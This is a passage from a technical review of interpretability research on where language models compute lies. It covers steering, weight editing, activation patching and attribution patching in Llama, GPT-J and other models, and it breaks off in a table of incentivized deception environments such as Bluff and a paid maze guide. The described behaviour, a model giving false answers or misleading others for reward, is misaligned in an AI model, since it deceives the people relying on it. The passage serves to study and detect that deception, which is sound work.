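Galeone and colleagues showed that the angle between the detection and steering directions does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable, although they had first hoped it might. They compared hallucination, which was hard to steer, with output format. The model normally wraps JSON, a data format, in extra formatting marks, and adding a single direction from the unembedding matrix at layers 20 to 25 stopped this every time. That direction also detected which format the model was about to use, yet a detection direction built from activations was nearly orthogonal to it. The easily steered behaviour therefore gave a similarly low cosine to hallucination when the researchers built the detection and steering directions independently. The angle depends on which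 of the many possible detection directions the researcher chooses. In the hallucination case, the two detection directions had a similarity of only 0.11 with each other.

They also removed the detection component from the stream, and the predicted next token hardly changed. The component therefore looks like the unused direction $v$ in the toy model. However, the analysis concerned the last of the model's 26 layers, so it shows only that the final step from the stream to the output does not rely on that component. Subtracting $u$ after layer 20 of the toy model would also have no effect, even though the MLP block had already used it.

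In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found similarly low cosines in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.01 to 0.09, between probe directions, which detect a value such as social justice, and contrast directions, which are taken from replies that emphasize it. The probe directions were still useful for steering. In a smaller Llama model, they shifted the emphasis towards the intended value, relative to other values, by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the uncorrected contrast directions.

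A direction that separates cases well can be poor for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resolves conflicting instructions, such as whether to use the past or the present tense. The difference-of-means direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 on steering success, while an average of several probes' directions scored 0.530. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the model's activations indicated whether its answer would be correct, but none of seven interventions based on that signal consistently improved its answers, though the evaluations were small.

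### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Changing a model's weights raises the same problem as steering its activations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that carry a fact are the best ones to edit. The tests used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one of their examples, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy an activation from the clean run into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

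$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For example, if restoring an activation raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, the tracing effect is about 0.5. MLP outputs were restored in groups of five neighbouring layers across the network, and the largest effect at any token was taken for each group.

The editing method, ROME, changed one weight matrix in a chosen MLP block so that the model would give a new, false answer. Each edit's score was the increase in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If a fact is easiest to overwrite where the model carries it, layers with larger tracing effects should have better edit scores.

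At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit scores was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

This result is partly due to ROME's average score being above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit closely copied the tracing procedure by training the model to give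 the right answer to the noisy prompt.

An edit at one layer may be able to override information that the model carries at earlier or later layers. This happens in the toy model when the researcher subtracts $3u$ after layer 2. A successful edit at layer 12 therefore would not show that the model computes its lies there, because the same edit might succeed at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It tests where the model carries a fact, which can differ from where a researcher can change what the model says. Choosing where to edit may still help in some cases. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used localized weight edits to correct failures of AI agents. In Qwen, the edits met every criterion in all three runs, with 3.3 million trained parameters instead of the 15 million used in ordinary fine-tuning. They failed in several other model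 families. Beating ordinary fine-tuning does not by itself show that the location mattered, since equally small edits elsewhere might do as well.

### Truthfulness edits at random heads

Inference-time intervention appears to give stronger evidence of location, because it acts on individual attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many probes performed close to chance, but the best one reached 83.3% accuracy.

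They ranked the heads by accuracy and steered the top 48. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the intervention changes the output $o_l^h$ to

$$o_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

where $\theta_l^h$ is the direction from false to true answers, $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The same addition applies at every generated token. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

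Li, Patel and colleagues also ran comparisons that seem to support the choice of heads and directions. In LLaMA-7B, steering the selected heads along difference-of-means directions raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering all heads raised it to 35.4%. Random directions gave 31.2%, and the probes' weight vectors gave 34.8%. So even at the same heads, the direction that best separated true from false answers was not the best one to add.

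Wang and Veitch repeated the steering method on Alpaca-7B, comparing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 randomly chosen sets of 16 heads. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked much better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. Taken alone, this result looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

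That comparison is flawed, however, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the directions. A head with an inaccurate probe is likely to get a noisy direction, so editing it may fail because the edit is poor rather than because the head is the wrong place to edit. A fair test would use the best possible edit at every location.

Wang and Veitch approximated the best edit by training it. They used pairs of true and false answers to the same question and an objective that makes the true answer more probable relative to the false one. For a set $S$ of chosen heads in a layer, the trained edit adds

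$$\langle a^l, o^l \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h^l\, b_h^l$$

to the residual stream. Here $b_h^l$ is the vector inserted at head $h$, $W_h^l$ is the matrix through which that head writes to the stream, and the product $\langle a^l, o^l \rangle$ sets the strength according to the current outputs of the layer's heads.

Applying these optimized edits to the 16 heads chosen by probes made the model about as truthful and informative as training the output matrices of all the heads. But editing the random sets of heads often worked just as well, so the probe-chosen heads no longer had the advantage they had shown under inference-time intervention.

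Sixteen heads might give the optimizer enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as training all the heads, though probes were not accurate on any of the five. If several heads can each fully control truthfulness, controlling it through one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

Part of the explanation may be that an edit at a head does not have to use anything the head normally does. It can just use the head's output matrix to write to the residual stream. One head in this model can write in 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and later components respond to many directions, so the optimizer may find a useful direction within those 128 dimensions. The edits are also less local than they look, because their strength can depend on every head in the layer, even though the vectors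 are inserted only at the chosen heads. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truth from other heads in the layer.

This weakens the claim that a random head is sufficient, but the original inference still fails, because the edit still works through a head that may have had nothing to do with truthfulness. The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may matter more for how the model ranks given answers than for what it writes.

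### What would tie a direction to a component

Steering still provides causal evidence. If adding a direction makes a model lie, and random directions of the same length don't, then that direction can influence lying. This may be all that a developer needs to control the behaviour. In the toy model, probing and steering at every layer would even point to the responsible components, because the probe starts to work after layer 5 and steering stops working after layer 20. The layers where a method starts or stops working are more informative than those in the middle of its working range. In a real model, however, several components may write or read the signal, which would make these changes gradual.

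Steering does not show whether the model normally uses the direction in the same way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with two simple tasks: Llama translated English words into Spanish, and Qwen changed verbs to the past tense. They shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and used steering to restore the correct behaviour. For comparison, they replaced the activations in the chosen layer and every later one with those from a prompt with correct examples.

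Steering achieved 82% of the reference effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but the vectors were respectively 26 and 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Replacing only the steered layer's activation with the natural one achieved less than 2% of the reference effect, and steering at natural strength achieved about the same. The successful intervention therefore did not recreate the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

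Shih and colleagues also give evidence that does connect an edit to later computation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to apply a sequence of operations and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state matched the result of applying the next operation to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. In one version, disabling a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, and restoring the connection's contribution brought the effect back. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, so a compact signal can depend on a spread-out set of components.

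Failed steering is equally weak evidence against a component. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied plus and minus sign errors in five models' mathematics. They calculated how much each layer's MLP block contributed to the sign the model wrote. In all five models, the decisive contributions came mostly from the last quarter of the network, but subtracting a sign direction corrected between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, the most resistant model, about 15 layers contributed redundantly to the sign, so the intervention hardly ever changed it.

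To connect a deception direction to a component, a researcher could first measure how much of the direction each head and MLP block writes in natural lying and honest runs. In the toy model, the difference between lying and honest runs is 3 for the head in layer 5 and 0 for every other component. The researcher could then remove only the part of that head's output along the direction during a lying run, check whether the lie disappears, and put it back to see whether the lie returns. Removing an equally large part of other heads' outputs would show whether the effect is specific to that head.

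The MLP block in layer 20 needs a different test because it uses $u$ without writing it. The researcher can subtract $3u$ from the input to that block alone, leaving the stream unchanged for every other component. If the block is what turns the signal into "Sydney", the model will answer "Canberra", even though a probe can still read $u$ after every layer from 5 to 32.

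## Testing attention heads and MLP blocks directly

Activation patching inserts an activation from one run of a model into another. It can test whether a lie depends on a particular attention head or MLP block. Unlike steering, it uses only activations the model has produced.

### The patching procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the method into three runs. To restore honesty in a lying run, a researcher would:

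1. run the honest prompt and save the activations;
2. run the lying prompt and record the output;
3. run the lying prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measure how far the output moves towards the honest answer.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest.

As with probes, the two prompts should differ as little as possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of asking which country a politician leads. Changing "Angela Merkel" to "Joe Biden" reveals components that handle the politician's identity, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because both runs need those. With honest and lying prompts about the same topic, patching will still pick up components that only write the answer, because the answer differs too.

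Small changes to the prompts can alter which heads appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. Patching found at most one of these heads when the two prompts differed in the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when the prompts differed in the first two names.

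The researcher also chooses whether to replace the whole residual stream after a layer, an MLP block's output or a single head's output, at one token position or several. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts. The positions must correspond in the two runs. Instructions to lie and to be honest often differ in length, so it helps to count positions back from the end of the prompt, where both runs contain the same question.

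The last choice is the output metric. A common one is the margin between the scores, or logits, of the two answers, which for the question about Australia's capital is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Canberra}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sydney})$$

The patching effect, like the tracing effect in causal tracing, is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. If the margin is 6 in the honest run, −2 in the lying run and 2 after patching, the patch closes 4 points of an 8-point gap, so the effect is 4 / 8 = 0.5.

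Both pairs of researchers prefer this margin to the probability of the correct answer. If only two answers are plausible, raising the margin from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 27% to 73%, but raising it from −6 to −4 raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Measured by probability, the same contribution can therefore look decisive or trivial depending on where the margin starts. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when the answer flips.

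The margin can also be misleading, because a patch can change it just by damaging the model. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model until it had no preference between the cities would give a margin of 0 and an effect of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

### Restoring honesty and inducing lies

Patching a component's honest activations into a lying run tests whether its original output was necessary for the lie. The reverse patch, from a lying run into an honest one, tests whether that output is sufficient to produce a lie.

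The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads copy the lying instruction to the last position, where an MLP block responds by favouring "Sydney". The block might respond when it receives a signal from either head, or only when it receives signals from both. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches just one head.

| The MLP block responds to | Honest output inserted into lying run | Lying output inserted into honest run |
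|---|---|---|
| Either head | Still lies | Lies |
| Both heads together | Tells the truth | Still tells the truth |

In each circuit, one direction of patching would miss both heads. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the circuits to the OR and AND gates of digital logic.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a case that resembles the first row. The experiment tested the heads whose outputs change most both when a statement is false and when a user's opinion is wrong. In 70-billion-parameter Llama models, inserting these heads' outputs from a clean run restored the clean behaviour, while inserting those of random heads did almost nothing. But replacing the same heads' outputs with average values did not show that the model needed them, presumably because other components carried the same information.

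A component can also be sufficient to produce a lie without being where the lie begins. In the toy model of the previous section, the head in layer 5 writes a signal and the MLP block in layer 20 turns it into "Sydney". Inserting the block's output from a lying run into an honest run produces the lie, even though the head wrote no signal in the honest run. This works because the inserted output already reflects the head's signal from the lying run.

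### Zero, mean and matched-run replacement

Patching from a matched run is one of several ways to replace an output. To compare them, suppose a head outputs three numbers. The first is 8 in every run, the second depends on the country and averages 0 across countries, and the third is 3 in lying runs and 0 in honest ones.

| Replacement | The head's output |
|---|---|
| None (lying run about Australia) | (8, 2, 3) |
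| Zero | (0, 0, 0) |
| Mean over equal numbers of honest and lying runs | (8, 0, 1.5) |
| Honest run about Australia | (8, 2, 0) |

Zeroing removes the lying signal, the information about the country, and a constant that later layers may rely on. If the model stops lying, any of these three removals could be the reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut models down to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more components to maintain performance when it used zero ablation. This would be expected if zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers unfamiliar inputs.

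The mean preserves the constant, but it loses the country and removes only half the lying signal. It also depends on which runs the researcher averages. Honest runs alone would give (8, 0, 0). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the output with the fixed value that least harms the model's performance. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from lost information than from an unsuitable replacement value.

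Copying activations from a matched honest run is the only replacement that changes just the lying signal, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. How well this works depends on how closely the two prompts are matched. Zeroing is still useful for permanently disabling a component, because a deployed model has no honest run to copy from.

### Forty-six heads in Llama-2-70b-chat

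In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) carried out an early, detailed search for the attention heads responsible for instructed lies. They studied Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers). The model judged simple statements on six topics as true or false. To make sure the statements were easy, the researchers kept only those that a much smaller Llama model judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

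The researchers had to write the start of each reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be "True" or "False". Without this, the model tended to write filler before "True" but not before "False", which biased the score of the next token. With suitable prompts, the model was over 95% accurate when told to be honest and under 5% when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was evidently using information about the correct answers when it gave wrong ones.

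Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on each head's output in honest runs to predict whether the statement was true, then tested it on lying runs. Up to about layer 23, many probes transferred well, with accuracies reaching 90%. In later layers, many were wrong far more often than right, with accuracies as low as 10%. This was an early sign of the reversal that Yang and colleagues later described as a rotation. Campbell and colleagues suggested that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23.

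Patching gave evidence for the same range of layers. Each patch replaced the outputs of all the heads in five neighbouring layers of a lying run with those from an honest run, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%.

These five layers contain 320 heads. Campbell and colleagues left out one head at a time, patched the rest, and checked whether accuracy fell, using 50 statements from the scientific facts topic and one pair of prompts. Accuracy fell for 46 of the heads. Patching only these 46, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model, gave 83% accuracy on the full topic, more than patching all 320. The team suspects that some of the other heads inhibit the correct answer, since leaving those out raised accuracy.

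With 50 statements, accuracy moves in steps of 2 percentage points. A head therefore made the list if leaving it out flipped one borderline answer, but not if it weakened the preference for "True" on every statement without flipping any answers. Most heads in these layers seemed to have no effect, probably in part because this measure is so coarse. The 83% is not entirely a test on new data, because the full topic includes the 50 statements used for selection.

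The other five topics provide a cleaner test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the same pair of prompts, with the 46 heads patched in both directions.

| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, with honest outputs | Honest, with lying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 48.2 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 9.3 |
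| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 13.1 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 40.0 |

The heads matter beyond scientific facts, but restoring honesty worked less well on every other topic. For inventions and chemical elements, the patched model was still wrong more often than right. Results near 50%, such as the 48.2% for cities in the last column, are ambiguous because a confused model would score about the same.

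The effect of patching also depended on the wording of the instruction. On scientific facts, patching the same 46 heads raised accuracy from 2.5% to 88.1% when the prompt told the model to answer "in a lying manner", but only from 2.5% to 44.0% when it asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner". The heads may therefore respond partly to the vocabulary of lying, and a request for inaccuracy may affect the answer through other components.

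When the prompt asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", inserting these heads' outputs from honest runs into lying runs raised accuracy on statements about companies from 2.3% to 97.7%. Inserting their outputs from lying runs into honest runs lowered accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%. The lies depended on these heads, but the heads' outputs could not produce lies alone, as in the second row of the two-head example.

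The effect also depended heavily on which token positions were patched. For the original prompts and scientific facts, patching the last 15 positions instead of the last 25 reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 70.4%. Patching the last 10 or the last 5 gave 35.2%, and patching only the final position gave 8.8%. Most of the heads' effect therefore comes from positions before the one where the answer appears. The prewritten start of the reply takes up roughly a dozen tokens, so the large drop between 15 and 10 positions probably involves the boundary between the user's question and the reply.

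Campbell and colleagues also measured how much each layer's attention output directly favoured the correct or incorrect answer. Layers before 40 contributed little, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most. The selected heads therefore affect the answer mainly by changing what later layers do. They leave open what information the heads carry, because the reversal could concern the truth of the statement, the intention to lie or the answer token.

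### The tokens before the reply in Llama-3.1-8B

Huan and colleagues tested MLP blocks and attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. They zeroed the components' outputs instead of patching them. A judge scored each reply 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a weaker one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. An average of 3 could mean that every reply was gibberish, or that a third were convincing lies and the rest were true.

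The tests focused on the chat-template tokens between the question and the reply, where the logit lens had shown candidate lies. Zeroing the MLP blocks at these tokens in five-layer windows reduced lying for windows between about layer 1 and layer 15, with the largest drop for the window centred on layer 2. A separate check confirmed that the model was telling the truth again, not just producing gibberish.

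Next, they blocked attention from the template tokens to particular words in the prompt. This tests a route between two positions, since the head can still attend to everything else. Blocking attention to the subject, "Australia", disrupted lying most around layer 10, and blocking attention to words such as "lie" disrupted it most around layers 11 and 12. Finally, they zeroed the output of all heads at the last position, one layer at a time, and found the largest effect around layer 13.

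On their account, the model combines the subject and the instruction at the template tokens, and the last position then receives the result at around layer 13. The attention results fit this well, but the MLP result is harder to interpret because early blocks can affect almost anything a model does. In GPT-2, for instance, Zhang and Nanda attribute large patching effects in the first three layers to the first MLP block, which strongly influences the output whatever the task.

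Huan and colleagues report that zeroing the same blocks had much less effect on honest answers. But the honest answer may not need the template tokens, since the logit lens showed "Canberra" at the question mark, before any of them. If a lie takes an extra step at those tokens, damaging that step in almost any way could restore the honest answer, even if the blocks have no special role in lying.

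They also zeroed individual heads in layers 13 and 15, using 50 prompts. Most had little effect, but head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15 had noticeably larger effects. They then searched all 1,024 heads for a set to remove, starting with the head whose removal reduced lying most and repeatedly adding the head that reduced it most in combination with those already chosen.

This search measured the probability of a wrong answer on questions the model normally gets right more than 90% of the time but almost always answers falsely when told to lie. With 12 heads zeroed, the model told to lie gave wrong answers about as rarely as it did without that instruction. In a longer example with 20 heads zeroed, the model correctly named Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon instead of describing him as a cook from New Orleans.

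The same experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, gave a similar pattern, though it is uncertain which layers are involved. Huan and colleagues place lying in layers 13 to 23 in their text but in layers 10 to 20 in a figure caption.

### A second search of the same model

Yang and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but tried to induce lies instead of preventing them. They used 20 prompts that asked for lies, with up to 100 statements for each. They replaced one head's output in an honest run with its average output over lying runs, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakened:

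$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{before}} - \text{LD}_{\text{after}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here LD is the margin between the correct and incorrect answers, "True" and "False". If patching reduces the margin from 4 to 3, the shift is 0.25 and the model still answers honestly. The answer flips only if the shift exceeds 1.

Most heads had almost no effect on the answer, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. When Yang and colleagues patched the top-ranked heads together, a handful recovered most of the effect, while equal numbers of random heads recovered almost none. The rotation of the truth direction increased along with the effect on the answer, which suggests the two have a common cause.

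| | Huan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run they changed | Lying | Honest |
| Replacement | Zero | Average over lying runs |
| Answer | One word, such as a city | "True" or "False" |
| Heads tested one at a time | Results shown for layers 13 and 15 | All layers |
| Strongest single heads | Layers 13 and 15 | Layers 13 to 15 |
| Comparison with random heads | Not reported | Almost no effect |

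Removing certain heads in these layers disrupts lies, and giving heads in these layers their outputs from lying runs pushes honest runs towards lies. Both effects appear in the same part of the network, at a relative depth of 41% to 47%. Because the two methods are so different, this agreement makes it less likely that either result is a side effect of the method.

The agreement is about layers, though, and may not extend to individual heads. Huan and colleagues chose layers 13 and 15 because of their earlier results and show no single-head results for other layers, so the strongest heads they report could only come from those two. They also don't list the layers of the 12 heads they removed. The range also differs from that of Campbell and colleagues, whose layers 19 to 23 of 80 lie at a relative depth of 24% to 29%. The studies differ in model, prompts and token positions, so the gap could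 have several causes.

The location of these heads is more certain than the information they carry. If the average over lying runs includes true and false statements equally, it contains little information about whether the next answer should be "True" or "False". Heads that still have an effect after this averaging probably carry the instruction to lie, which later components would then have to combine with whether the statement is true.

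Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide indirect support from a related behaviour in the same model. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Comparing runs with and without the opinion would identify both heads that carry the opinion and heads that only write the model's chosen letter.

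To separate these, they added runs with no opinion in which they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, which changes the letter the model should give. They then patched last-position activations from the original run into both kinds of altered run. Replacing the residual stream began to restore the original letter at around layer 12 when an opinion was present, but only from layer 17 when the letters had been swapped.

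Individual heads showed the same division. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in the opinion runs correlated strongly with its effect in the swapped runs (0.85), so these heads probably retrieve answers in general. In earlier layers, the correlation was 0.26, and several heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Without the swapped runs, both groups would have looked like "sycophancy heads".

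Layers 13 to 15 fall in the earlier group, which makes it more plausible that the heads found in the lying experiments carry an instruction rather than write the answer. But following a user's opinion differs from obeying an instruction to lie, and neither lying experiment included a comparable control.

### Limits on precision

Changing five layers at a time makes it hard to tell which layer matters. If only layer 12 matters, changing any five-layer window centred on layers 10 to 14 will have an effect. Huan and colleagues found attention to the subject at layer 10 and to the instruction at layers 11 to 12. These layers are closer together than the width of the window, so the results can't establish that the model reads the subject first. The location of the readout, around layer 13, is more precise because they tested it one layer at a time.

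Patching a window of layers can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, and compared patching several layers together with adding up the effects of patching each layer alone. The peak from joint patching was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects with three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone, or patching them all may stop corrupted information from flowing between them. A window result therefore applies to the whole group of layers. Campbell and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing one to four layers at a time, and layer 19 stood out in each case.

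The methods of selecting heads can also miss relevant ones. Choosing the best 12 of 1,024 heads by testing every combination would require about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ trials. The greedy search needs about 12,000 because it judges each head only in combination with those already chosen. But if two heads can each carry the instruction, removing one has no effect while the other remains, so the search may never select either.

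The leave-one-out search of Campbell and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It starts with every head patched to its honest output, then restores one head at a time to its lying output. This search finds both of two heads if either can produce the lie alone, but misses both if the lie needs them together. Real heads have graded effects, which makes these failures less absolute, but neither 46 nor 12 is a reliable count of the heads that lying requires.

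A greedy search can also select heads by chance, just as choosing layers on the test data can make a steering range look better than it is. Huan and colleagues don't say whether they used separate questions to choose the 12 heads and to measure the reduction in lying.

All three lying experiments located heads using one-word answers. A longer lie involves choices at many tokens, and the heads that matter may change as the answer continues. Chen and colleagues tested whether their early heads still mattered when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, and eight of the top ten heads were the same as in the multiple-choice task. But they scored only the first token of the answer.

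Merrill and Srivastava scored whole sentences instead. At the point where a model's written reasoning committed to deception, they compared the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same text. They ranked heads by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching, and measured how much an intervention reduced the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. The model might still tell the same lie in different words, so they also steered the selected heads while it wrote and counted how many sampled continuations ended in deception.

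## Searching more widely and more finely

Exact activation patching needs at least one run of the model for every component and every pair of prompts. If a run takes one second, testing each of the 5,120 heads in Llama-2-70b-chat on one pair of prompts takes about 85 minutes. Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that work together, but there are

$$\frac{5{,}120 \times 5{,}119}{2} \approx 13.1 \text{ million}$$

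pairs of heads, and testing them all would take about 152 days. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects first, then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching predicts the effect of a patch from the slope of the output metric. Suppose a component outputs $a_L$ in a lying run and $a_H$ in the matched honest run, and $M$ is the margin by which the model prefers Canberra to Sydney. Patching the honest output into the lying run changes the margin by

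$$\Delta = M(a_H) - M(a_L)$$

For a small change in the component's output, the margin changes roughly in proportion to it, so

$$\Delta \approx (a_H - a_L) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_L)$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the margin changes as one number in the output increases. If a head outputs (1, 3) in the lying run and (1.5, 1) in the honest run, the difference is (0.5, −2). With a gradient of (2, −1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) = 3, so the patch should move the margin three points towards Canberra.

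The method replaces 5,120 patched runs with an honest run, a lying run and a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. One backward pass is enough because it gives the gradient for every component at once.

The same calculation can score the connection, or edge, between two components. The researcher multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. In the toy model with a head in layer 5 and an MLP block in layer 20, component scores would show that both matter, and the edge score would also show that the head affects the answer through that block.

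Attribution patching still misses heads that matter only in combination. It estimates the effect of patching two heads together by adding their separate estimates, which leaves out any interaction between them.

### When the slope misleads

Suppose a head writes a signal of strength $s$, which is 3 in the lying run and 0 in the honest run, and the margin in between is

$$M(s) = (s - 3)^2 - 2$$

The margin is −2 when the model lies and 7 when it is honest, so patching the head restores 9 points. But attribution patching estimates an effect of 0, because the slope, $2(s - 3)$, is 0 at $s = 3$. The lying signal is already so strong that weakening it slightly barely changes the margin. In the other direction, attribution patching overestimates the effect. The slope at $s = 0$ is −6, so it predicts that raising the signal by 3 will lower the margin by 18, twice the true effect.

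Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. At signal strengths of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are −1, −3 and −5, which average −3. Multiplying this average by the change in the signal, also −3, gives the correct answer, 9. Researchers can interpolate between the two prompts' input vectors, which takes one pass per step. They can also interpolate between the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

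Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead correct the estimate with a term for curvature. With $\delta = a_H - a_L$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the corrected estimate is

$$\Delta \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

In the example, $H$ is 2 and the correction is ½ × 9 × 2 = 9, which is the amount missing from the first estimate. When the activations are far apart, one correction can overshoot, so the method can also divide the change into smaller steps and correct each one.

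Most of the curvature comes from later parts of the network. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. Corrections based only on the neuron made the estimates worse.

They compared estimates with exact patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary.

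| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The corrections worked well for names in the larger model but barely helped with factual recall, and a single correction doubled the error in Pythia. The lying experiments also use factual questions, so they are closer to factual recall than to the name task. Lying and honest prompts may be even harder to correct for, because they often differ by several words, while the factual prompts here differed by a single token. The size of the error for deception is unknown.

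Zhang and Wang also offer a warning sign, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla_a M|}$$

In Pythia-410M, 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half scored above 0.3, but only 36% of all components scoring above 0.3 had estimates that inaccurate. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that detects repeated names. Attribution patching ranked this head 27th, and the correction raised it to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th under exact patching.

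A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would have missed this one. Exact patching can remove heads that attribution patching overrates, but it can't recover a head left off the shortlist, so it makes sense to also test some low-ranked heads with high warning scores.

### The heads behind a deceptive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava ranked heads using attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate. Their scenarios came from five environments in which one side has private information and a reason to mislead the other.

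| Environment | Incentive to deceive | What counts as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Card game (Bluff) | Winning the game | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
| Maze guide | Payment for each instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
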